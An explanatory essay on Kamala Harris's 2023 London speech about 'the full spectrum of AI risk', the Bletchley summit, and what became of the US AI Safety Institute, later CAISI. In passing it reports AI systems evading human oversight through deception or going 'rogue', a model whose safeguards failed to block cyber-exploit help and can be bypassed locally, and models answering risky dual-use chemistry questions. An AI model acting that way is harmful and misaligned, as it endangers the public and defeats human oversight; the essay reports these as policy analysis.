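# Kamala Harris's November 2023 London speech on the full spectrum of AI risks

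## What did Harris say in London, and what was the occasion?

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States, gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Embassy in London. She was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit, which she attended the next day. The British government had called this international meeting to discuss dangers from the most advanced AI systems. Harris argued that the word "safety" should cover more than those dangers. She said it should include both threats to humanity as a whole and the harms that AI already does to individuals, communities and democratic institutions. She called this range "the full spectrum of AI risk". In the speech, which lasted about 15 minutes, she also announced several American initiatives.

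### The summit and the executive order

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Its subject was "frontier AI", which *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The government chose to focus on misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy because work on those was already under way. It limited the meeting to around 100 participants.

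On 26 October, shortly before Harris's speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed the risks of AI in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted a statement in which hundreds of experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and raised the possibility that humanity "could lose control of AI completely". He called that case extreme and most unlikely, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He also promised a British AI Safety Institute to test new models, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

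President Joe Biden was more willing to impose rules. On 30 October, two days before Harris spoke, he signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to federal departments that needed no vote in Congress. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), developers of any model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health would have to notify the government when training it and share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. As Nover pointed out in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, many leading companies had already promised to do this voluntarily, and the order made it mandatory. The order also covered standards for screening synthetic biological material and labels for AI-generated content.

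Biden's order also told agencies to give landlords, benefits programmes and federal contractors guidance on avoiding discriminatory algorithms, and to draw up good practice for using AI in sentencing, parole and policing. It told them to collect reports of harm from AI in health care, study AI's effect on jobs, and write standards for the government's own use of AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

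Harris had been working on AI policy for some months before the London speech. On 4 May 2023 she met the chief executives of leading American AI companies and told them that the private sector has an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of its products (Harris (2023), *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*). In the same statement she recalled working as attorney general of California to protect older people from online scammers and women from online harassment. She used both groups as examples again in London. In a summary issued after the speech, archived as the American Presidency Project's *VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future of AI*, the White House credited the May meeting with producing voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies. It also said that Harris had gathered consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders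 in July to discuss AI's risks.

### The argument Harris was joining

People concerned about AI had spent much of 2023 arguing over which of its dangers governments should deal with first. Some put catastrophic risks first, arguing that the damage could be vast and that governments must prepare before the dangerous systems exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told reporters that nobody should "wait till the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that he considered nearer-term problems equally important.

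Their opponents were often less accommodating. A typical essay, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argues that wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography are the real threat, and that the end of humanity is an imagined one. Some critics also suspected a motive, since they thought companies gained when ministers worried about products that did not exist yet. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that "frontier model" is a moving target which leaves the models already on sale outside regulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* repeated this complaint before the summit.

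If ministers have limited time and political will, working on runaway superintelligence leaves them less of both for addressing housing discrimination. The two concerns conflict far less if the same remedies serve both. An essay in Time argued that they do, tracing present harms and future dangers to shared root causes, made worse by pressures that include competition and weak accountability. Harris's staff took the same view. In their briefing note for the speech, they acknowledged that many voices wanted an "overriding focus on the catastrophic threats", but answered that governments can and must address both kinds of harm.

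### The speech

The briefing note survives because the White House passed it to the pool reporter, the journalist who files notes for the rest of the press. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, put the audience at around 250 people from business, civil society, universities and foreign partners. It included former prime minister Theresa May and about two dozen members of Harris's college sorority in pink and green. Harris spoke from 1:44 to 1:59 p.m. Officials gave the speech three aims: to define AI safety, to present the administration's vision, and to set out American steps as "a model for global action". They also said Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI".

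According to the White House transcript, Harris opened with AI's benefits, naming new medicines, better harvests and help against climate change. She then turned to its harms, starting with cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". After a pause, she agreed that these threats are profound and demand global action.

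The turn followed at once: other threats are doing harm now and "to many people, also feel existential". Harris made the point through four questions, asking in each case whether the harm is not existential for someone:

- An older man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.
- A woman's abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs.
- A young father goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition.
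- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-enabled disinformation. (Here the "someone" is democracy.)

She drew her definition of AI safety from these. To define it, she said, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole as well as threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. Her definition was broader than the wording of Biden's order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order lists "safe and secure" as one of eight guiding principles and covers civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy under others, whereas Harris included all of them in safety. British officials could hardly object to her definition, since their own introduction to the summit described AI safety as preventing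 harms to anyone from individuals to the whole world, but they disagreed with her about what the two-day meeting should focus on.

Harris never mentioned AI escaping human control. The cyberattacks and bioweapons she described involve people misusing AI, and every other harm she described comes from a faulty system or an ill-intentioned user. Yet loss of control was half of the summit's declared focus, and Biden's order lists the ability to evade human oversight through deception among the things that make a model dangerous. Her phrase "threats to humanity as a whole" is broad enough to include loss of control, but a listener who knew only this speech would not have learned that anyone worried about it, which is odd in an appeal to consider the full spectrum of AI risks.

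Harris then spoke about her mother, a breast cancer researcher at a publicly funded university, and moved from there to a vision of AI "used to advance the public interest", with privacy protected, opportunity shared and democracies stronger. After some examples from the executive order, she came to the announcements:

- a United States AI Safety Institute;
- requirements for the federal government's own use of AI;
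- 30 countries joining an American-led declaration on military AI;
- an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies.

Harris ended the speech by discussing AI companies. She called their voluntary commitments, which included reporting vulnerabilities in their models and keeping those models out of the hands of bad actors, an initial step and "a minimum — minimum — baseline." She said history has shown that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy. She therefore wanted Congress to legislate quickly without stifling innovation, and said existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies in the meantime. She said that she and Biden rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She did not say what a bill should contain, or what to do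 if a protective rule did slow a company down.

Some lines that newspapers attributed to Harris are not in the transcript. Chan and Lawless (2023) wrote in their Associated Press report, *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI*, that she stressed "societal harms that are already happening" and a commitment to hold companies accountable "on behalf of the people". Both phrases come from the briefing note.

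### How London took it

The press treated the speech as a diplomatic event at least as much as an argument about risk. Politico called it "a gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on unrealised existential risks, and also "a raw show of U.S. power". The article, reprinted in *FLASHBACK* (2024) by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that admired Harris, quotes a White House official confirming the second description: "You're picking up what we're putting down." Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, rejected the premise of the rebuke, calling the distinction between short-term and long-term risks "overblown" because companies were already training far more powerful models.

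The speech's timing caused the most irritation. Harris spoke on the summit's opening day, some 50 miles from the venue. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), she gave it away from the conference so that journalists would cover it more. Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, thought the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". Some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak, according to a Reuters report that Thomas carried in the newspaper Eastern Eye. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. A source in Britain's technology department said they would "obviously prefer it" if guests stayed.

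Officially, the two governments had no quarrel. A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had disclosed their plan for an institute months before and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. That evening, Sunak welcomed Harris to Downing Street and told her, "Your speech today was incredibly significant" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*). He was complimenting a guest in front of reporters, so the remark deserves little weight.

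Critics on the right were openly hostile. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) called it an "impressively rubbish speech". It argued that people were wrongly imprisoned and misinformed long before AI, and that Harris had used the familiar language of civil rights when the technology "might kill all of us". In the United States, the Republican National Committee circulated clips. The Washington Examiner (2023) presented the trip as a chance for Harris to improve her standing before an election year. In a September poll, 36% of Americans approved of her and 56% disapproved.

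### The next day at Bletchley Park

Harris was the last leader to arrive on 2 November. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, noted that she answered a shouted question about whether the summit would make a difference ("I do. I do.") and ignored another about whether AI would "exterminate us". She attended two sessions, one with other leaders and one that added company executives and civil society. Both sessions were private, so only the White House's advance description of her message is public. That message was to manage the full spectrum of risks and put people's wellbeing ahead of profit.

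Afterwards, Harris was blunter with reporters than she had been at the embassy. In Harris (2023), *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, she said part of the American role had been "to require that there be some understanding and appreciation" of the full spectrum of AI risks. She said existential threats should be defined by "who they may harm" as well as what they are. She named disinformation as one of the greatest threats to democracy and cited the Senate's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which she had helped conduct. Most of the other questions were about the war in Gaza.

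Harris thought the American voice had been "significant" at the summit, above all in making civil society an equal participant. Her office does seem to have helped, as an unnamed source cited by ITPro Today said it worked to get civil society leaders invited. But "equal" overstates civil society's role. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says most of the civil society organisations in town met separately at the British Library because they were not on the guest list.

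The summit documents do not show much movement toward Harris's position either. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union affirmed that fairness, bias and privacy needed urgent attention, as did catastrophic harm. But British ministers announced that text as the summit opened, before Harris had spoken, though American officials may have pressed for the wording earlier. The chair's summary of the two days, which the UK government also published, listed misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as the potential harms that participants had found "particularly pressing".

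## Is it right to call harms to individuals "existential"?

Harris's four questions to her London audience were based on a shorter one. In a briefing note that Bilbassy-Charters circulated, a White House official wrote that Harris, when speaking about AI, had "often asked: existential to whom?" The official explained that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, but that the harms people suffer now "can feel existential to individuals". The note also lists other questions Harris thought should guide work on AI, including whose biases go into the code, who suffers the harms most acutely and who has been included in the discussions.

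As a chain of steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A threat is existential if it could end the existence of whoever faces it, or wreck it beyond repair.
2. Some present uses of AI do this to individuals, or leave them feeling that it has happened.
3. So those harms are existential for the people who suffer them.
4. AI safety deals with existential threats.
5. So AI safety must deal with those harms too.

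Harris never stated steps 1 and 4, but her argument needs something like them. In the White House transcript, she moves from her four questions to her definition of AI safety with the word "accordingly", as if the definition followed from the questions.

A person can reject step 3, a claim about the meaning of a word, and still accept step 5, which concerns what governments should work on. If AI safety means protecting people from serious harm by AI, then it covers a wrongful jailing caused by AI, because that is a serious harm. Road safety officials likewise try to prevent broken legs without calling them existential.

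### Four documented cases

Harris named no one in her examples, but all four have counterparts on record. The older man who loses his healthcare plan closely resembles Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91, and that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. Unlike the man in Harris's example, Lokken kept his plan, but his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They blame nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others.

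The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, as Potter, a critic of insurers, explains. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were mistakes. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, though it could still be bad. Potter also cites internal documents in which naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

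The plaintiffs sued on 14 November 2023, thirteen days after the speech, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), and the two sides are still arguing over evidence and pleadings. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that dispute for later but required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The court also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital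 care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the software caused the increase.

The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. So no court has yet decided whether there was a "faulty AI algorithm". The plaintiffs could win even if every prediction was accurate, because the promise was about who would make the decision.

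Deepfake abuse is easier to establish. In a 2024 survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% reported being victims of fake intimate images. Since Harris spoke, the United States has made it a federal crime to publish such images of someone without consent, under the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act also covers Harris's example, because it punishes threats to publish the images in order to intimidate or coerce. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and must act within 48 hours of a valid request.

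The best-known wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match is that of Robert Williams, a Black father of two young girls. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him outside his home in front of his family because software had matched his driving licence photo to a poor image of a man stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In a June 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, though they are still allowed to use the software. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, so it still binds the department in late 2026.

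Disinformation is the example with the least support. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Regulators fined the political consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Half involved no attempt to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI. This is some evidence against a "flood" in 2024, with the tools available then, but it is little evidence about elections since.

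These cases support step 2 unevenly. Losing care at 91 can literally be a matter of life and death. Thirty hours in a cell for someone else's crime is a grave injustice, but calling it existential is somewhat of a stretch. Harris's example, though, was a father in prison, and years there would be easier to call existential.

### One word with two meanings

The obvious objection is that "existential" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means something closer to "ruinous", while in step 4 it has the technical sense of a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Researchers treat extinction as a special case because nobody would be left to recover from it. That reason does not apply when one person is ruined, however completely, because other people can still compensate the family and change the rules, as Detroit eventually did.

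Harris said these harms "feel" existential when she introduced her examples, and her officials used "feel" in their note. Her defenders are therefore half right if they reply that she said only that. But she left the word out of all four questions that followed. When she asked, "Is that not existential for him?", she was asking about the harm itself and expected the answer to be yes.

A better reply is that Harris asked for action on both kinds of threat without claiming that a cancelled health plan is as bad as a pandemic. She also used "existential" just as loosely for larger threats, applying it to a bioweapon that endangers "the lives of millions". That would be a catastrophe, but in a world of eight billion people it would not by itself be extinction. She was using the word as politicians generally do, to mean very serious. Step 3 is fine as ordinary English, but it doesn't support step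 5, which has to rest on the simpler claim that serious harms deserve attention.

A more literal argument connects the two ends of the spectrum. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that existing AI systems, though below human level, could affect human survival by worsening dangers that researchers had already identified from other sources. Of Harris's four examples, disinformation fits this argument best, because a public that cannot agree on basic facts will probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis worse. It is hard to see how one wrongful arrest would have a similar effect.

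Her short question is useful even to people who dislike her answer. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises nearly the same point on behalf of the global South when it asks whose livelihood is at stake in fears of an AI apocalypse. It cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models existed. It accepts that existential risks should not be dismissed altogether, but objects to treating them as the most important. Harris offered very little on how to set these priorities.

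### A spectrum with no ranking

The phrase "full spectrum" covers which risks an official should list, but not which to address first. A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows how much that leaves undecided.

Suppose AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 8 million deaths. Suppose also that faulty algorithms are certain to wrong 10 million people, and that each wrong counts as one hundredth of a death. Those wrongs are equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so the expected toll from extinction is 80 times as large. If the chance of extinction is instead 1 in 100,000, its expected toll drops to 80,000 deaths, and the present harms are larger.

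The comparison also depends on how much governments can reduce each harm. Suppose new rules on algorithms would prevent half of the present harm, the equivalent of 50,000 deaths. At the earlier extinction odds of 1 in 1,000, a programme that removed 1% of the risk would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, more than the rules would. If it removed only 0.5%, it would prevent 40,000, fewer than the rules would. Extinction is far worse still if we count the future generations who would never be born, but people disagree about whether to count them.

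Two officials could therefore both accept Harris's definition and spend their budgets in opposite ways. A definition does not have to rank the harms it covers. Medicine covers both acne and cancer, and doctors set priorities separately. But somebody still has to set priorities among AI harms, and "we must manage all these dangers" does not explain how to do it.

The missing ranking is also a problem for critics who want extinction off the agenda. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that principle, critics who dismiss extinction as speculative have to estimate how unlikely it is. The principle shows only that the risk belongs on the list, where Harris had already put it, and doesn't settle how much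 of the budget a small risk should get.

### Did Harris take extinction seriously?

Readers who worry about extinction disagreed about how seriously Harris took it. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written as she was about to become the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate, reported that she took the risks seriously, quoting her words about "the very existence of humanity" and her call for legislation. Other readers thought she mentioned these dangers out of courtesy to her hosts, since she was in Britain for a summit about them, and that she gave them only two sentences before moving on to harms she cared about more. They said that someone truly afraid for the species would not turn straight from human extinction to one man's health insurance.

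Both readings go beyond what Harris said. Transformer presented her as calling for laws to tackle existential risks, but she asked for legislation just after discussing customers, communities and democracies, and she never tied the request to extinction. The sceptics counted among her present-day concerns her announcement that developers would have to submit safety test results to the government, but such tests are at least as relevant to bioweapons as to biased algorithms. Officials also prepared the speech to make a diplomatic point, so it is poor evidence of what Harris privately fears.

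### The worry that "safety" is too small a word

Harris's critics who worried about extinction thought she had stretched the definition of AI safety too far. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, also objected to her definition, but he argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) that people concerned with present harms should not want to be included in AI safety at all.

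Chen accepted that uniting the two camps was smart politics, but he worried about the remedies that follow when a problem is treated as a safety problem. The natural ones are audits, standards and reporting requirements, which don't address what he sees as the real trouble. He thinks AI is profitable because of constant surveillance and the declining power of workers. Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he compared this approach to that of the Truman administration, which promoted racial equality as a "right to safety" from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made lawful violence look legitimate, and reformers who had set out to end the violence modernised the police instead.

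The cases above give Chen some support. If the documents Potter cites are accurate, an auditor could certify nH Predict as perfectly accurate on average and still miss the problem, which is that the company disciplines staff for departing from an average. Detroit's settlement is also the kind of procedural fix Chen describes, since the police keep the software and follow better rules when they use it.

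But the better rules are worth having, because they would have kept Robert Williams out of jail. Chen's one historical example of "safety" crowding out larger reforms comes from policing, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is likely with AI. Calling something a safety issue also doesn't stop people from using other tools. Lokken's family is suing for breach of contract, and Harris reminded her audience that existing consumer protection law applied to AI companies.

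### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Much of the hostility between the camps rests on the factual claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. If it does, Harris's promise to address both is harder to keep. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into premises and a conclusion and finds the links between them weak. For example, critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives could distract from current harms by opposing regulation while recommending self-regulation, or by speaking only of abstract future systems and playing down present problems.

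Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

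The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, raising ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which should have fallen if the distraction claim were right, rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. They rose by 0.12 in the third, but that increase was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

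In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics of extinction talk would predict. The difference fell just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance.

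In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this would mean that people think bias or job losses would matter about as much as a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps both ratings fell near the same part of a ten-point scale. Many people may also use words like "impact" much as Harris used "existential", judging a harm by its effect on their own lives.

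Reading five headlines does not make people stop caring about bias. But Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of survey volunteers, and the critics were mostly worried about ministers, regulators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. The events of late 2023 are ambiguous evidence on this, since Biden's order dealt with both kinds of harm while the Bletchley summit deliberately left bias to other forums.

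### Seoul, October 2026

Three years later, in *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances*, a speech at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul, Harris (2026) said the world had not faced an existential risk on the scale and complexity of AI's since the advent of nuclear weapons. She named three dangers, "by the industry's own admission": bioweapons that could kill millions, cyberattacks that could paralyse financial, energy and health systems, and loss of control, in which AI agents "go rogue, untethered to human oversight". A Reuters report of 14 October, published in The Straits Times as *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), listed the three as cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control.

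Harris's London speech had already included two of the three dangers on the Seoul list. It did not include the third, loss of control, which people who study extinction from AI discuss most. Harris also extended the word "existential" to harms to individuals, whereas every danger on the Seoul list threatens whole societies.

She was also demanding more than in 2023, when she asked for legislation that would not stifle innovation. In Seoul she said she had called for a slowdown of frontier AI development while governments set up guardrails, and she wanted independent testing, an "emergency safety shut-off" and an effort to bring China into talks. She kept some of the older, broader definition, saying the guardrails should make privacy "paramount" and guarantee equal access to opportunity. But this time she ranked her priorities, saying that "safety and security come first".

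## What became of the AI Safety Institute and the rules for federal use of AI?

The institute Harris announced still exists in late 2026, under its third name, but it does only part of the job she described. According to the White House fact sheet issued with the speech, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. In January 2023, NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide in general terms to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The institute's job was to turn the framework into practical resources for engineers, such as benchmarks, software tools and red-team tests.

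The institute's planned work covered both ends of the spectrum of risks Harris described. It would evaluate models for "dangerous capabilities" and look for ways to reduce them. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on subjects including watermarking AI-generated content and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The guidance would have an effect only if a regulator used it to write or enforce a rule.

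The institute could test models, publish its findings and advise other officials, but it had no power to block a model. Biden's executive order gave the government some leverage by requiring developers of the riskiest models to share their test results, but that requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, the institute has depended on companies agreeing to give it access to their models.

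### From US AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and it had a small first budget of $10 million that March, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page from the EA Crux Project. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results before the end of the year.

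In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mission to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still uses this phrase. The duties listed there do not include algorithmic discrimination or watermarking, but they do include several that Harris had not mentioned: looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems, tracking international competition, and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, the first of which was supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy.

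The administration cut the institute's work on harms to individuals and kept its work on large-scale threats. The remaining work fairly closely matches the opening of Harris's speech, which described two threats to humanity, cyberattacks and bioweapons.

An example of the narrower work is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026 under a February 2025 research agreement with the centre. The government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

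How the models decided when to answer is more worrying than the accuracy figures. Scale's researchers had expected a model to refuse when a question looked risky and had little benefit, and to answer when it looked safe and had a large benefit. They found no such pattern. Models that had recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. A company could act on such a finding but is not required to.

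### More than 40 evaluations, mostly unseen

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing models before release, assessing them afterwards and joint research (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The administration had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its priorities. On paper, the centre now had better access to unreleased models than it had under Biden.

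CAISI also said that day that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, a figure repeated in UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). It had published only a handful, including the two joint tests from 2024 and evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Most of the 40 therefore seem to have been shared only among the centre, the developers and the rest of the government. There can be good reasons for withholding results, since a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack might help an attacker, but outsiders then can't judge whether the tests were any good.

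It then became unclear whether CAISI would keep publishing even its few reports. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gave the testing of models' cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three bodies were to build a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI, and according to other reports, officials had told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

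Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to two White House officials. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had served the country by exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed, and wanted the two bodies to work together, with CAISI free to publish "to the extent possible". His office released the letter four days later as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued almost entirely from competition with China, which was probably the argument most likely to persuade this White House.

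The halt was only partial, as the centre released an assessment on 17 July of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The centre added that people who run the model on their own computers can get round the safeguards.

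Publishing this in July would make sense if the instruction covered only American models, but Budd's letter doesn't quote the instruction. If the instruction did cover only American models, the public can read about the weaknesses of Chinese models but must take American ones largely on trust.

### A testing body that others can ignore

In 2026 the government showed that it could stop a model by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had little to do with either decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. According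 to Transformer, nobody in government or at the companies is "legally obliged to listen" to the centre.

The same article compares CAISI unfavourably with the British institute, which also lacks regulatory powers. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI, and the same is true of Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. This suggests that CAISI found less, though the documents would not include classified or unpublished findings. CAISI's smaller budget explains part of the gap. Transformer put its funding at about $15 million for the year, counting half of a two-year loan, and the British institute's at almost six times as much. An Associated Press report in November put CAISI's at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure. The ratios differ mainly because only Transformer's counts the loan, and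 both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and one report said the post had always been temporary. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) says that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST.

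On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

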